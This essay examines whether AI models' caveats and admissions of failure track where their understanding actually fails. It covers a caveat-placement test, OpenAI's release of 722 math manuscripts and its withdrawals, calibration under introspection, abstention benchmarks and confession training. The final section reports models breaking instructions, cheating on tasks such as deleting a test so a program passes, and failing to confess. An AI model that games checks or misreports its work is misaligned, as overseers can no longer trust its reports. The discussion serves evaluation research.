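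If a specific caveat expresses the explainer's personal doubt ("I'm not sure why there are two"), the explainer should answer follow-up questions badly more often on that point than on others. If it describes a limit of the theory or of a simplified account, someone who understands the limit should be able to say what happens beyond it. The oceanographer's caveat is of the second kind, so it shouldn't count as misplaced just because she knows the answer.

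We can check an admission of failure against what the explainer did. A false confession is an admission of failure by an explainer who succeeded, and a missed failure is a failure presented as a success. Before counting either, we have to decide what counts as success. The small OpenAI model that learned a board game, for example, could play it but not state its rules.

### The caveat-placement test

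Here is one way to find out whether the doubts in a long explanation are in the right places:

1. Divide the explanation into sub-claims, and record which of them the explainer expressed doubt about.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen those doubts write follow-up questions for every sub-claim. Otherwise, the questions might be harder where the explainer sounded unsure.
3. Put the questions to the explainer and count a sub-claim as failed if it gets most of its questions wrong.
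4. Compare the failure rates with and without a caveat.

As an invented example, suppose an explanation has 20 sub-claims, 5 of them with caveats. The model fails follow-up questions about 4 of those 5 and about 3 of the other 15.

| | Failed | Passed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| No caveat | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| All sub-claims | 7 | 13 | 35% |

The caveats are well placed. They cover 4 of the 7 weak sub-claims (57%) and 1 of the 13 sound ones (8%), so a caveat is about 7.4 times as likely on a weak sub-claim as on a sound one. For a missing caveat, this likelihood ratio is about 0.46, which is mild evidence that the explainer understands that point. A disclaimer over the whole explanation covers all 20 sub-claims, so its ratio is 1 and the chance of failure on each one is still 35%.

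More caveats catch more failures, but each caveat becomes less informative. If the explainer had put caveats on 15 of the 20 sub-claims, including all 7 weak ones, 8 of the 13 sound ones would also have had a caveat. The ratio of the caveat rate among weak sub-claims to the rate among sound ones would then fall to about 1.6.

One explanation is not much evidence. If the explainer had placed its five caveats at random, at least four would have landed on weak sub-claims about 3% of the time, and anyone who tests many explanations will find a few such flukes. More explanations would solve that problem, but they wouldn't show why the caveats are well placed. A model could have learned which parts of a subject people usually find hard, such as the second high tide, and put its caveats there.

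A model's caveats may reflect what is generally hard or where that model in particular is weak. Giving the same follow-up questions to several other models could help separate these possibilities. If the other models fail at the same points, the caveats may reflect general difficulty. If the caveats also mark points where the explaining model fails and the others succeed, it probably has some information about its own weaknesses. Both kinds of caveat help a reader decide what to check, but only the second is good evidence that the model can identify the limits of its own understanding.

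No study seems to have tested whether the caveats in language models' long explanations fall where understanding fails. Researchers have compared confidence with correctness for short answers, and decisiveness with confidence for the steps of a reasoning trace. Mancoridis and colleagues asked the follow-up questions but didn't count the caveats. The physics students who said where they got lost in a worked example provided close to the data needed, but there were only eight of them.

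### A general warning over 722 manuscripts

A recent release of mathematical research shows what a reader can do with a general warning when the results are hard to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with results from an unreleased internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

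Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, the warning applies to about 216 of them.

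The warning is more useful than a disclaimer over all 722 manuscripts, because it lets a reader separate the formalised results from the rest. But it doesn't help the reader choose which of the 216 to read. If 22 of them contained a serious error (again an invented figure), a reader who picked 27 at random would find two or three of the errors. If the model had attached caveats as accurately as in the example with 20 sub-claims, it would have flagged about 27 results, and about 13 of those would contain an error.

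The first serious error came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, and that OpenAI withdrew all three. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a note to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap, and revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions.

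Those notes are specific caveats, though they came after the fact. A mathematician who reads one knows which step fails and can look for other work that relies on it, such as the two dependent manuscripts. The original warning applied to all three manuscripts, but also to hundreds of others that may be fine.

Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae attributes the withdrawals to errors detected by experts. In both accounts, a separate check found the error. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness was hard to establish without expert review for another set of research problems.

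### What a formal check adds

If the proof-checking program Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from its assumptions, and a reader no longer needs to worry about a wrong sign in the middle. A hedge can't guarantee that the steps are correct. Lean rejects a faulty step no matter how confident the model is or how fluently it wrote the proof.

The formal theorem still has to match the claim in the manuscript. Suppose a manuscript says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean statement covers only even numbers below a million. A computer could verify the proof, but the manuscript's claim would remain unproven. Someone who understands both statements has to compare them. A formal check also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

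OpenAI could have released only checked results, as it did on 1 August, when it published ten results that each came with a formal proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and thought seven were notable. According to Infobae, only one of the seven had a formal check. That is a small sample from one field, but it suggests that the overall share of results with a Lean version may be a poor guide to whether the results a particular reader cares about have one.

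A checked proof may also fail as an explanation. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Even if Lean verified such a proof, he would still not know why the result holds. The proof would be evidence that the model can solve the problem, and if the problem was really open, the model could not have solved it by reciting a textbook. We would need to ask further questions to find out whether the model could explain its idea or say what would change under weaker assumptions.

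The same article shows that a model can easily produce a severe warning. Its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and the model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The quoted verdict doesn't identify a faulty step, so it is no more useful to a mathematician than OpenAI's own warning. If the model had written "the inequality in the second lemma points the wrong way", readers would have had something they could check in minutes.

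Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve, of which there are thousands, according to the company. Infobae presents this as an argument about open science, but the failures would also help show how reliably the model admits that it has failed. For each unsolved problem, the model either admitted that it had no proof or presented a faulty one as complete. If two models each solved 372 problems out of 4,000, but only one admitted failure on most of the others, a mathematician would have far more reason to read a new proof from that model.

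### Asking a model to criticise its answer

Reasoning models often fail to admit doubt even when asked how sure they are. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models, dating from December 2024 to February 2025, answer questions from five benchmarks and state their confidence as a percentage. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. When they reasoned for longer, they became more overconfident, especially in their wrong answers.

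Mei and colleagues write that the models are well calibrated when they recall knowledge and poorly calibrated when a question needs expertise. But their example of poor calibration is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The difficulty of the questions probably explains the difference in calibration better than their type does, since high accuracy can hide overconfidence, as Mei and colleagues note.

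The researchers then tried what they call introspection. They gave a reasoning model the trace and the answer, and asked it to assess how likely the answer was to be right. The mildest version used neutral instructions. In a stricter version, they told the model to look for flaws, and in the strictest, they also hid the original confidence.

In one case, a model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, reasoning from roughly when the two men were active. The right answer is 1969. When asked to find flaws, the model objected that the reasoning relied on inexact guesses about the artists' lives, and lowered its confidence to 20%. This is a good caveat because it identifies the step that went wrong, but the model gave it only when told to criticise.

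Stricter introspection improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The improvements don't show that the models found their mistakes. An instruction to find flaws may just make an overconfident model lower all its confidence scores. That would improve calibration but, like the guesser's constant 20%, wouldn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues measured the average and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, and neither measure would reveal this problem.

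The content of the criticisms would be more informative, because a model can find something to object to in almost any trace, including one that leads to the right answer. To learn whether its objections are worth reading, someone would have to compare how often the model identifies a real error when the answer is wrong with how often it invents one when the answer is right.

### Questions that nobody could answer

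A model that gives an answer with a stated confidence of 20% has still not admitted failure. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions that leave out necessary information, contain a false premise or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were not much better at abstaining than smaller ones.

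Some of these abstentions are evidence of understanding. If someone asks how far a car travels in two hours without giving its speed, a student who understands motion will notice that the question can't be answered. A student who has only memorised worked examples may assume a speed of 60 miles an hour. "I can't tell from this" is stronger evidence if the student adds "because you haven't given the speed", since anyone can check that reason.

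Other abstentions concern the limits of what the model knows, and a model could be good at one kind and bad at the other. A model can spot a missing speed by attending to the question, whereas it has to assess its own attempt before it can admit that it can't fill a gap in a proof, since the question may be sound. A model that declined every question would have a perfect record on the unanswerable ones, so a model's admissions mean little until we know how often it declines questions it could have answered. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also give developers a reason to train models out of both kinds of abstention.

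### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit failures in a separate confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer was supposed to follow and states whether the model followed them. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore doesn't lose the reward for the task by admitting it.

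This removes much of the pressure to hide a failure. If a single score covered both, a model might earn more by presenting a faulty answer as complete. It is like an exam in which students keep the marks for answers they copied and get extra marks for correctly saying which ones those were.

OpenAI reported that, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of failures it didn't confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would have failed to confess 22% of its failures if it broke its instructions in 20% of responses (4.4 out of 20), and 88% if it broke them in 5%.

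How much a confession should change a reader's mind also depends on how often the model confesses falsely. Suppose the model breaks its instructions in 20% of responses and confesses to 78% of those. If it also confesses in 5% of the responses that followed instructions, the likelihood ratio is about 16, and about four out of five confessions are true. If that 5% rises to 40%, the ratio drops to about 2 and only about a third of confessions are true, even though the model still misses 22% of its failures.

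These confessions mainly concern whether the model followed instructions, which is often easier to determine than whether it understood a subject. A model that deletes a test to make its program pass has a record of that in its output, but there may be no such record when it misjudges slant rhymes, and even an honest model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. In principle, the same training could cover explanations. The model would list each sub-claim in its confession and predict whether it could answer new questions about that claim. A judge would then have to ask those questions, because the explanation alone wouldn't show whether the predictions were honest or correct.
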